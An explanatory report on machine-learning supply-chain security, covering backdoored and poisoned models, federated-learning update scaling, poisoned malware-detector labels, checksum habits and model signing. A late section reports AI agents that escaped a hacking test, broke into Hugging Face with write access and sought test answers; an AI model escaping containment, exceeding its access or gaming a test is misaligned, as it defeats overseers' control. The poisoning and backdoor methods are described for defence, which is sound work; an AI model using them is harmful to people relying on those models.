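Distributing such an app is harder, but attackers have done it. *Scaling Up* (2025) reports that a repackaged copy of the game Pokémon Go appeared in an unofficial app store within 72 hours of the game's release in 2016. The copy gave its makers control of the victim's phone, including the camera and audio recorder. Installing apps from outside the official store is common and fairly simple on Android but far less common on iPhones, according to *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025). A repackaged app also has a different signature from the original, but this exposes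 the change only if the phone or its owner checks who made the app.

An attacker who can persuade people to install a fake app can usually steal from them directly, as the makers of the false Pokémon Go could. Altering a model therefore seems worth the effort mainly when the attacker needs the model to produce a particular wrong answer or wants to avoid malware scanners. Li and colleagues submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, and none reported a problem.

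An attacker can also reach users of the official app through its developer. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays inactive in a full-precision model and becomes active when a developer quantises the model to run on phones. The developer could test the downloaded model carefully, find nothing, and publish a backdoored app in good faith. The attack requires the developer to choose the attacker's model, but users do not have to install an app from an unofficial source.

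### Training on many phones at once

Federated learning trains one model on data from many phones without collecting the data. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google uses it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri.

Training proceeds in rounds. A server picks some of the phones and sends them the current model. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and returns an update, the list of changes that this training made to the weights. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. If G is the model's weights and Δ₁ to Δₙ are the updates from n phones, then

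G_new = G_old + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n.

The server never sees the data, so it can't check whether an update came from honest training. Someone who controls a phone can give the app false data and let it compute the update as usual, or tamper with the app and send any update they choose.

Consider a single weight and ten phones. Nine honest phones each report a change of +0.1, and the attacker controls the tenth. The attacker wants the weight to fall by 0.5. If the tampered phone simply reports −0.5, the average is

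(9 × 0.1 − 0.5) / 10 = +0.04,

and the weight still rises. The attacker therefore scales up the update to outweigh the others. Reporting −5.9 gives

(9 × 0.1 − 5.9) / 10 = −0.5,

which is exactly the change the attacker wanted. By doing the same for every weight, an attacker who could predict the other updates could replace the whole shared model with a backdoored one in a single round.

The usual remedy is to limit the size of each update. The server measures the size ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and compares it with a limit τ. If the update is too large, the server multiplies it by τ/‖Δ‖, which reduces its size to τ but keeps its direction. With a limit of 0.2, the tampered phone's −5.9 becomes −0.2, and the average is

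(9 × 0.1 − 0.2) / 10 = +0.07.

The attacker has now slowed the honest change but would need to control at least four of the ten phones to reverse it.

A size limit gives less protection when the honest phones' updates don't counteract the tampered phone's. Suppose training on the honest phones' data leaves a certain weight unchanged, so they all report 0. The tampered phone can then lower that weight by 0.02 in every round it joins, or by 0.5 over 25 such rounds. This may help a backdoor with a rare trigger, because ordinary users' data hardly ever contains the trigger.

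### How many phones the attacker needs

Servers choose phones at random for each training round, so an attacker who controls only a few may wait a long time between rounds that include one of them. If one phone in 10,000 is tampered with and each round uses 100 phones, that phone has a 1% chance of being chosen each round. At that rate, it would need roughly 2,500 rounds of training to take part in 25, the number in the example.

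Researchers often assume a much stronger attacker. *XFED* (2026) tests a new attack with 10,000 phones, 20% of them malicious. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that many earlier attacks rely on a fixed number of tampered phones joining every round. They calculate that if a system picks 10 of 100 phones at random, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four in a round. When they repeated published attacks under more realistic conditions, the results varied widely between datasets, and several attacks stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

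Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include two Google researchers, tested how much attackers controlling smaller shares of phones could lower a model's overall accuracy. They did not study backdoors. On a test of handwritten characters, a model trained by plain averaging had 83.4% accuracy without an attack. Accuracy fell to 81.4% when 0.1% of the phones held false data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% sent tampered updates. They call plain averaging highly robust, which seems too strong given the ten-point loss. But Gboard has about a billion installations, so 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. A popular repackaged keyboard might give an attacker that many, if the server accepted its updates.

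Simple defences worked well in their tests. If the server limited the size of updates or used a similar method, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of phones were tampered with. Limiting how much data each phone could contribute also worked against false data. This limit matters because, as Chen and colleagues explain, many servers give more weight to phones with more data. If the server relies on each phone to report how much it has, a tampered phone can gain influence by exaggerating.

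It is not clear how many real systems use these defences. Chen and colleagues list nine federated learning platforms from industry, and only two offer a method for resisting poisoned updates. Four use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the total of the updates but not any individual one. This protects users' privacy but also prevents the server from directly checking for an update that is too large.

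### Samples sent to a shared training set

Many developers train on data that apps send them, such as search histories or corrected spellings. An outsider can contribute to this training data by tampering with a copy of the app so that it sends invented records. The attacker sends only data, so they can't scale up a model update to increase its effect, but they may not need to, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could be enough for a simple backdoor.

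Apps can also serve as training data. Developers of malware detectors collect apps, label each one harmless or malicious, and train a model to tell them apart. They often take the labels from VirusTotal, which keeps the files that people submit and records how many antivirus programs flag each one. Lan and colleagues showed how an attacker could get harmless apps into such a collection labeled as malicious.

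Researchers took harmless Android apps, added a tiny file that antivirus programs recognise as malicious, and repackaged them. One of these files was only 55 bytes long. The file sat in a folder of images and other resources and never ran, so the apps remained harmless. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 antivirus programs flagged each one. They also submitted 20,284 apps repackaged without the added file, and no program flagged any of those, so the added file caused the false labels.

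Lan and colleagues had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps to avoid contaminating real training sets, then simulated the rest of the attack with TikTok as the target. They created slightly different versions of the description that a detector uses to represent the app, labelled them all malicious and added them to about 32,000 training examples. When the detectors were set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, five false examples, about 0.015% of the total, made three kinds of detector classify the real TikTok as malware while barely changing their overall performance. At a stricter setting of 0.1%, even 10 to 50 false examples fooled the most vulnerable detector only about half the time.

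The attack has no trigger, so anyone who checks the unaltered TikTok app with the poisoned detector gets the wrong answer. This could help a competitor or a government that wants the app blocked.

In a real attack, the attacker would have to build working copies of TikTok that match the invented descriptions, and a detector's developer would have to include them in a training set. The simulation skipped both steps. But the attacker would need very little access, because anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal and nobody has to install the altered app.

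## How often people check sources, and what threat models should assume

Most of the attacks described so far get much easier when people accept files without checking who made them or whether they have changed. The evidence on how often people check is patchy, and nearly all of it is discouraging.

### A wrong hash that nobody mentioned

In 2017 the most popular source of trained image models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that listed 39 of them. Each entry normally linked to a GitHub page that gave a download address for the weights and a hash of the file. The weights were usually on another server. Gu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could edit the wiki to point to a different model, break into the server, or replace the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted.

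Caffe, the software that ran these models, came with a download script that compared each file with its published hash. Anyone who downloaded a file by hand had to compare the two themselves. Gu and colleagues found that the published hash of one model, Network in Network, did not match its file. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, and none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries had no hash.

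The mismatch probably had an innocent cause. The page's history contained an older hash that didn't match either, and Gu and colleagues guess that the uploader had replaced the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Some users may also have noticed the problem and not commented. But the page would have looked the same if an attacker had swapped the file.

Other scripts converted Caffe models for use with TensorFlow and similar software, so a tampered model could have spread to people who had never heard of the Model Zoo. Conversion produces a new file, so those people could not have checked it against the original hash.

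### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched on a much larger scale for evidence of checks. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, then searched GitHub for code that mentioned them by name. They found 3,757 of the models (22%) mentioned across 5,040 projects. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the models into 419 new ones.

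The scanner flags features that an attacker could use, such as a pickle file, so a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The flagged model with the most mentions, 976, is a tiny test model that Hugging Face itself published, and developers use it mainly in automated tests. The most widely used flagged model that isn't for testing sorts text by sentiment and has more than 655,000 downloads. It was flagged because of its pickle file. Only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from it had switched to Safetensors.

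Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test files, to see how developers load flagged models. Their software traced each model's name through the code and looked for recurring patterns. Often the code passed the name straight to a loading function. Sometimes it stored the name in a variable first, or passed it through a function the developer had written. In other cases an "if" statement came before the loading step, but it only decided which model to load or checked whether a copy was already on disk. None of the recurring patterns included a hash comparison or any other check on where the model came from.

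They also examined whether the code would expose its users to the weakness the scanner had flagged. They found 533 places where code loaded a risky file in a way that could trigger it. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard offered by the loading function. In the other 272, the function had no such safeguard.

These results show that checks are uncommon in this code, but some developers may still make them. The software kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each library, so it would have missed a check that only a few developers used. It also discarded most of the text in the code before searching for patterns. That text could have included the hash that specifies the exact version of a model, so code that specified a version could have looked the same as code that didn't.

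The sample also leaves out developers who saw the warning and picked another model, and a company that checks models by hand may leave no sign of it in its code. Some of the code may never run. But the search could not cover private projects, so the true number of projects that use flagged models is probably higher.

Developers' tools give them little help with checking sources. For software packages, audit programs warn about known problems, and a project can keep a list of expected hashes. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent that warns developers when they load a flagged model. Hugging Face's documentation recommends specifying an exact version, but the software does not require it.

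### People and assistants who install programs

Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people for *Towards Usable Checksums* (2018) and found that most internet users in the United States get computer programs from outside app stores, such as from developers' websites. These users have to judge for themselves whether a file is genuine. Some websites help by publishing a checksum, a hash that users can compare with the hash of the file they receive.

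Meylan and Cherubini used eye tracking to watch 40 people compare checksums by hand, and found the process cumbersome and error-prone. Most people never get the chance to do this, because only 0.01% of the websites in the researchers' sample that linked to programs published checksums. In a four-month trial with 134 people, a browser extension that compared checksums automatically greatly reduced errors. These results suggest that the main problem is the lack of checksums and convenient tools, rather than carelessness.

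Even published checksums are often poor. Bernard, Coudert and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Usage of Checksums for Web Downloads*, collected 277 web pages with checksums. Many used weak hash functions, and some checksums did not match their files. If most mismatches come from neglect, as the one in the Model Zoo probably did, users may learn to ignore them.

AI coding assistants now install much of the software that developers use. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked three models to install six research programs. Shan made nine copies of each program, most with some evidence of origin, such as a signature or a signed record of how the program was built. In two of the nine, the signature came from the wrong party.

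The assistants opened any of this evidence before installing in only nine of 1,920 trials (0.5%). They never ran a command to verify it, so a forged signature would have worked as well as a genuine one.

The 0.5% depends heavily on which models Shan tested. A small model that usually finished in two steps accounted for 1,200 of the trials and never opened any of the evidence. All nine cases in which a model looked at the evidence came from Claude Sonnet 5, which did so in 2.5% of its trials. But Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, did not look once in a smaller additional test of 50 trials.

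The assistants also had little reason to be suspicious. Their instructions were to install a copy already on the machine, which had no internet connection. An assistant choosing between strangers' packages online might be more careful. Requiring the assistant to ask for approval before each command did not help, but a script approved every request, so the test does not show what a careful person would have caught.

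### What an unchecked download lets in

Anyone writing a threat model has to decide what the attacker controls. A download from a stranger can expose the user to attackers with very different powers:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can change | How a download exposes the user | Does checking the source help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the training data | Examples and perhaps their labels | The publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data | No, if the publisher is honest |
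| All of the training | Data, loss, random numbers and weights | The attacker publishes the model | Only if the user has reason to distrust the publisher |
| The distribution channel | Any file, after training | The attacker replaces or imitates a genuine release | Yes |
| The user's machine | Anything the user can change, including later training runs | The download contains code that runs on the machine | Yes, unless the publisher is the attacker |

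Checking the source is little use to someone who hires a dishonest trainer, because the customer already knows who trained the model.

A hired trainer and a stranger who publishes a model can both control the whole of training, but the hired trainer usually knows more about how the model will be used. The firm that trained the door camera knew what the model was for and whose faces it had to recognise. A publisher usually has to guess what users will do with the model, and users may retrain parts of it. In the Swedish sign test, the attacker could cause errors but couldn't choose which ones. However, a publisher can reach thousands of users with one upload, while a hired firm can attack only its customers.

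Most backdoors also require the attacker to get the trigger into the model's input. Suppose a factory uses a downloaded model only on readings from its own sensors. The person who uploaded the model has no easy way to set off a backdoor, but malicious code in the same download could still steal the factory's passwords. An agent that reads web pages is much more exposed, because an attacker can put the trigger on a page.

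### Defences that expect an honest trainer

Early poisoning research usually assumed that the attacker could influence only a fixed share of the training data. Gu and colleagues note that this assumption made sense when models were cheap to train and people had little reason to outsource the work. Many defences still depend on it.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes defences that work before, during or after training. Before training, a developer can remove examples that look very different from others with the same label. During training, the developer can limit how much any one example changes the weights.

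Suppose that each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and the developer shrinks any gradient larger than a limit C. If a share p of the batch is poisoned, the poisoned examples can contribute at most

p × C

to the size of that average. With 1% of the batch poisoned, this is 0.01C. As with the size limit in federated learning, a backdoor with a rare trigger may still get through, but the limit does restrict someone who can only add data.

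The limit C protects the user only if p is small, the trainer applies the limit, and the user receives the weights that the training run produced. It does not restrict a malicious trainer, who can poison the whole batch, ignore the limit, or edit the weights afterwards.

Cleaning the data first has the same weakness. The door camera company could check every employee photograph before sending it to the outside firm and find nothing wrong, because the engineer adds the glasses later. Cinà and colleagues conclude that customers who outsource training cannot use defences that work before or during it. People who download a finished model cannot use them either.

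These users can only apply defences to the trained model or to the inputs they give it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, by Cinà and colleagues, lists several, including inspecting the model, trying to remove a backdoor from it, and filtering out inputs that may contain a trigger. A user's options depend on whether they have the model's weights and some clean data, so someone who can only query the model through a provider has fewer.

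A claim that a model can tolerate, say, 1% poisoned data therefore depends on the training procedure, and is useless to a customer who can't tell whether the trainer followed it.

### Whether researchers assume too much access

Researchers may assume attackers have more access than they usually do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data. Only 4.7% said third parties could access both the training data and the finished model's inputs, both of which a backdoor attack through the data normally needs.

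Grosse and colleagues compared their survey answers with 32 research papers on backdoors, 20 of which assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of the people surveyed took that much of their data from public sources. The researchers conclude that published threat models often overstate what an attacker can do.

This is a fair criticism of attacks that need a tenth of the data, but later attacks need far less. Souly and colleagues got a simple backdoor into their largest model with 250 documents, or 0.00016% of its training text. An attacker may also reach a closed dataset indirectly. Among the people who said third parties had no access to their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an outsider could have planted examples before anyone collected them.

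In the survey, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker can poison a model that a company later uses without touching the company's own data. The 4.7% figure therefore leaves out an important route of attack.

Such an attacker would usually still need to get a trigger to the model. About 39.5% of participants said that third parties could query theirs. If this had nothing to do with whether they used third-party models, the share who did both would be

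0.481 × 0.395 ≈ 0.19,

or 19%, about four times the 4.7%. The true overlap could be higher or lower. The 19% also shouldn't be read as the share in serious danger, because many of those third-party models presumably came from large, well-known companies rather than anonymous uploaders.

These figures are all rough. Grosse and colleagues relied on what people said about their own systems and put the margin of error at around six percentage points. A quarter of participants left at least one of the main access questions blank, and the answers date from mid-2023.

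Another reason to doubt the threat is that real incidents look very different from the research. None of the real attacks described so far is a confirmed case of a backdoor in a model's weights, and most involved ordinary malware. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers had already found about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code when loaded.

Attackers have good reason to prefer malware to backdoors because it is easier to profit from, but investigators are also far more likely to find it. They can read a script and work out what it does, whereas Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can learn how a model will behave simply by inspecting its weights. Malware is easier for victims to notice as well, because they may find money missing or get an antivirus warning, while a backdoor may produce only one wrong answer.

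The scanner Nguyen and colleagues used for their list checks for suspicious changes to a model's architecture, but not for poisoned training data. They examined the weaknesses it reported in 289 of the models, and none was a backdoor. This is very weak evidence of how many of those models learned a backdoor in training.

If attackers have released b backdoored models, and investigators have a chance d of discovering each one, the expected number of known cases is

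b × d.

When the chance of detecting a backdoor is close to zero, investigators will probably find no cases whether there are no backdoored models or several hundred. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and no evidence that they are common. Malware in model downloads is an established threat. Backdoors have been shown to be possible, but nobody knows how common they are in practice.

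### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

The scan of Hugging Face in November 2026 gives a rate of

5 / 3,270,000 ≈ 0.0000015,

or about 1.5 malicious repositories per million. This would be the chance of downloading a malicious model if people picked repositories at random. In practice, the chance that a given download is malicious is

(share of repositories that are malicious) × (average downloads of a malicious repository) / (average downloads of all repositories).

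The five malicious models averaged 486 downloads each, more than most models on the hub ever get, but they were far less popular than the small group of repositories that account for almost all downloads. Someone who uses only the official releases of well-known developers was probably at less risk from these five than the figure of 1.5 per million suggests.

The risk was much higher for people searching for a free copy of a model that had just come out, because one of the attackers chose names to attract them. Suppose such a search brings up 200 repositories and two are malicious. A user who picks one at random then has a 1% chance of getting a malicious model, several thousand times the rate for the hub as a whole. (The numbers in this search are invented.)

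A scan also misses anything that the hub has already removed. If attackers upload a malicious models a day and each stays online for L days, the average number online at any moment is

a × L.

Two of the five models were online for about three days with the instruction to start their malware. If all malicious models lasted three days, an average of five online at once would mean about 1.7 uploads a day, or roughly 600 a year. This shows how a low count on one day could be consistent with many attacks over a year. It isn't an estimate of the real number, because one scan is too little data and all five models came from two accounts.

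The count also depends on what the scan can detect. If it catches a share s of the malicious models, the true number is about 5/s, or about ten if it catches half. But the November scan did not test weights for backdoors, so s is zero for backdoored models, and the result sets no upper limit on how many there are.

Researchers could try to put an upper limit on the share of models with backdoors by testing a random sample. If that share were q, the chance of finding none in n models with a perfect test would be (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. Researchers would therefore need to test about 30,000 models, and find no backdoors, to be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 10,000 had one. This calculation assumes a test that never misses a backdoor, and no such test exists.

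Testing every model on the hub could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, and a test found all of them but also flagged 1% of clean models. Among 3.27 million models, it would correctly flag 327 and wrongly flag about 32,700. Only about 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor, so developers might reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

Rates like these are most useful for judging attacks on whoever happens to download a file. For someone just trying out a new model at home, malicious code is the more pressing concern, because it can harm almost anyone who runs it. The door camera company has to consider a particular person who wants to get into its building. The share of bad models on Hugging Face is almost no help in judging whether that person could bribe an engineer at the firm that trains the camera's model, so the company's threat model should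 include a malicious trainer even if such attacks are rare elsewhere.

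## Proving who released a file and that it is unchanged

A company can check who released a model, and whether anyone has changed it since, without running it. The usual tool is a digital signature, but a model normally arrives as a folder of files, and a signature on the weights alone doesn't protect the others. The door camera's folder might contain the weights, a settings file and a list that matches each number the model can output to an employee's name. An attacker who swaps two names in that list can make the camera identify a cleaner as the administrator without changing the weights.

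### Signing every file at once

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format that covers the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. The signing software first computes a hash of every file. If fᵢ is file number i and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(fᵢ).

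SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit hashes. The chance that another file happens to have the same hash is 2^−256, which is small enough to ignore.

The software then writes the files' names and hashes into a list called the manifest, M, and uses the signer's secret key, sk, to compute a signature from it:

M = (name₁, h₁), (name₂, h₂), …, (nameₙ, hₙ)

s = Sign(sk, M).

The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

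The user's software hashes each downloaded file and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It then uses the signer's public key to check that s is a valid signature of M. If someone has changed the list of names, its hash won't match the one in the manifest. If they have also changed the hash in the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

An attacker could still alter the files, write a new manifest and sign it with their own key. To catch this, the software also checks that the signer is the person or organisation the user expected. The user has to supply that identity and should get it from somewhere other than the download page.

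*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step, such as when someone uploads the model, puts it in an application or builds another model from it. Signing early matters because attackers may reach a model before its release. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that in October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks, a company that trains and runs models for customers, and viewed some customers' datasets and unfinished weights. It does not report that they changed anything, but if they had, a signature added at upload would have covered the altered weights.

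### Signing without a permanent key

A publisher who signs files with the same secret key for years has to protect it all that time, because anyone who steals it can sign files in the publisher's name. Sigstore is a free service that removes the need to keep a long-term key. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys and logs in with an existing account, such as an email address or an automated job on GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account for about ten minutes. The software signs the model and deletes the secret key.

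By the time anyone downloads the model, the certificate has expired, so the user needs evidence that the signer made the signature during the ten minutes it was valid. Sigstore can provide this by recording the signature and certificate in a public log. The publisher uploads proof of the log entry along with the model.

The log also lets a company look for signatures that somebody else has made in its name. If a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log makes the release visible, but the company has to be watching the log to notice. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates this protection when it suggests that the log prevents such a release.

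The ten-minute limit recently turned out to have a hole in it. In December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed that an attacker who stole a single login token could go on signing files indefinitely. The flaw involved Ed25519, a signature method that does arithmetic with points on a curve. An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R and a number S, and it is valid if

S·B = R + k·A,

where B is a fixed point, A is the public key and k is a number computed partly from the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. With that key, k·A is zero for every message, so the message has no effect on the result. If S is 0 and R is also the zero point, the signature is valid for any file at all. An attacker could get a timestamp for this one signature within the ten minutes and then attach it to new files for years.

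Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Anyone who checks signatures with an older version needs to update.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its example is Llama 3.1, which Meta made. The signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but the user still relies on NVIDIA to have obtained and packaged Meta's weights correctly.

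NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download its certificate from the same catalog service as the model. An intruder who controlled the catalog could supply an altered model with a matching signature and certificate. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier download would notice that the new one was different.

Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, has tried signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model on upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and displays a "signed" status on the model's page. The case study calls this both an integration and an experiment, so it is better evidence that a hub can sign uploads than that Kaggle's users now depend on the signatures.

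The case study does not include Hugging Face among the hubs that have adopted the format. Hugging Face does let developers sign commits, which are the individual changes they make to a repository, but few had done so when Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared it with three sites for ordinary software. These are their results for 2023:

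| Registry | What it holds | Policy on signing | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Programs packed with everything they need to run | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Models | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

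On Hugging Face, developers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. The invalid signatures probably don't indicate attacks, since problems with public keys caused more than 99% of failures on Maven Central and PyPI. Schorlemmer and colleagues couldn't determine the causes on Hugging Face because it doesn't publish its users' keys. A valid signature on a commit covers only that change, and the same repository may contain unsigned changes by other people.

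The registries' own policies seem to matter most. Signing on PyPI fell after the site removed features that encouraged it, but famous attacks on software suppliers, such as the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, had no measurable effect on how often developers signed. Nothing else in the study came close to the 97% signing rate under Maven Central's requirement. The four registries differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that a signing requirement would work as well on Hugging Face.

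Requiring signatures doesn't ensure that they are good. On Maven Central, 15.0% of signatures depended on a key that had expired, and the researchers couldn't find the public key for another 7.3%. Sigstore's short-lived keys should prevent most failures of this kind. Docker Hub had no invalid signatures because its tool checks each one as the developer creates it.

These figures are three years old, and OpenSSF's format didn't exist when the researchers collected them. NVIDIA announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, though Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* reports that the sale has not closed. NVIDIA's experience with signing models in its own catalog may not transfer easily to Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, because NVIDIA's staff sign only models they release themselves.

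### Four attacks on a signed model

Suppose the firm signs the door camera model and someone replaces the weights on their way to the company. The new weights don't match the manifest, and the attacker can't sign a new manifest as the firm, so the check fails. The attacker might instead remove the signature, or substitute an older model that the firm did sign. The company therefore has to refuse unsigned models and know which version it ordered. On a hub where almost nothing is signed, users have little reason to find a missing signature suspicious.

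A look-alike account is harder to catch. An attacker can register a name that resembles the firm's, upload a bad model and sign it with the look-alike account's identity. The hashes will match and the signature will be valid. The fake Privacy Filter could have passed the same checks. Kaggle's prototype allows only authorised users to sign for an organisation, but a look-alike is a separate account, so its page would also show the "signed" status. OpenSSF's claim that signing ends the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or an impostor holds only for users who compare the signer's identity with one they already know to be Meta's.

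Signing protects against a stolen hub account only if the thief can't use that account to get a signature. If the firm signs on its own machines with a separate login, a thief who has only the firm's hub password can upload a model but can't sign it. If the hub signs everything on arrival, as in Kaggle's prototype, the thief's model gets a valid signature. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) makes the same point about sites that sign ordinary software packages.

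In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for computer vision. They published their first malicious versions through the project's own automated release process, which gave them valid attestations (signed statements about where a file came from). They uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and the lack of attestations on those files helped investigators tell the two batches apart. A user who required a valid attestation would have rejected the later files but still installed the earlier ones.

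Signing doesn't stop a dishonest engineer from planting a backdoor before his firm signs the file. If someone discovers the backdoor later, though, the signature ties the firm to that exact file, so the firm can't plausibly blame someone who handled it afterwards. This may deter a firm that cares about its reputation, but it is less likely to deter an engineer who expects his employer to take the blame.

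### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who controls a download site can replace both the file and its hash, so a hash from the same site gives no protection against them. A hash that the user recorded earlier is better evidence because the attacker can't change it. But as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, a recorded hash shows only that the file is the same as before, and the file may have been wrong from the start.

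The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that this is a practical concern. The intruders were AI agents running OpenAI's models, and they had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes between what the agents accessed, what they could have changed and what they did change. They reached production systems and a small number of source-code repositories, and gained write as well as read access.

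The agents do not appear to have altered any public model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. A fuller technical report followed on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, reviewers found no unauthorised changes to the source code, and the company's published software packages matched their expected hashes. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the test. The agents were apparently looking for answers to the test, which poisoning a model would not have helped them find.

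Most of this evidence comes from Hugging Face, which worked with outside forensic specialists. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its understanding of what the agents had done (OpenAI, 2026). When noze wrote its summary, nobody had published an independent forensic account.

The comparison with expected hashes covered Hugging Face's own software, but users of the millions of models uploaded by others had to rely on the company's statement that it had found no evidence of tampering. If a publisher had signed a model outside the hub, the model's users could have checked their own copies. A signature from the hub would have been less useful because, as Schorlemmer and colleagues note, users can't detect changes made while the registry is handling a file.

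OpenSSF recommends that model hubs confirm publishers' identities to Sigstore so that models can be signed during upload. This is convenient, but an intruder with enough control over the hub could pose as any publisher and obtain valid signatures. Sigstore keeps its log outside the hub, so a publisher watching the log could spot the false entries.

### Records of what went into a model

A signature identifies the files but not what the developer used to make them. A bill of materials lists a product's components. For the door camera model, an AI bill of materials might list the model the firm started from, a hash of the photographs, the versions of the training libraries and the licence for each part.

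SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how a piece of software was built. A SLSA record lists the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated process that built it. Nesbitt found that PyPI's usual kind of attestation records only which approved publisher uploaded the file.

Such records are most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used model, a firm with good records can quickly list every product it has built from that model instead of tracing each product's history by hand. The same applies to a malicious release of a package such as LiteLLM.

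Software can also act on these records. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) set up servers that checked each model's bill of materials before running it. The servers refused one model, despite its valid signature, because its licence broke the rules. A similar rule could refuse any model whose record named a parent model with a known backdoor.

But the person who writes the record can lie. The engineer could enter the hash of the company's clean photographs and then train on the doctored ones. The firm's signature would show that it stood by the record, but not that the record was true. Ruling this out would take proof of how the training was done.

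Much of this is still being planned for models. OpenSSF's format has an optional space for extra details, but Maruseac and colleagues describe information about training data as something to add later. Developers of ordinary software have also had trouble with these records. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub discussions about SLSA that found the main obstacles were complicated set-up and unclear communication.

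### Signed apps and verified developers

Android requires developers to sign their apps, and a phone accepts an update only if the developer signed it with the same key as the installed version. If an attacker repackaged the guards' app with an altered model, phones that already had the real app would reject the copy as an update. This check would not protect a guard installing the app on a new phone, because anyone can make a signing key without giving a name.

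Google's developer verification connects the key to a person or company. Developers must prove their identity to Google and register their apps, even if they don't use Google's store. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The worldwide rollout will start with seven app distributors in January 2027 and extend over several months to every source of apps, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026).

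The rule covers certified devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, an alternative app store, estimates that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, 2026). Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of installs.

People can still install unregistered apps, but it takes longer. *Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027* describes the steps. The user has to turn on the phone's developer settings, allow apps from unverified developers, go through a check that nobody is forcing them to do this, and wait 24 hours. The wait should make it harder for a scammer on a call to rush someone into installing a fake app.

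Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, objects that developers must pay Google, accept its terms, show government identification and prove they hold their signing key. It argues that people will no longer be able to share an app with friends without Google's approval. This is overstated, since students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying or showing identification, and anyone willing to wait a day can install what they like.

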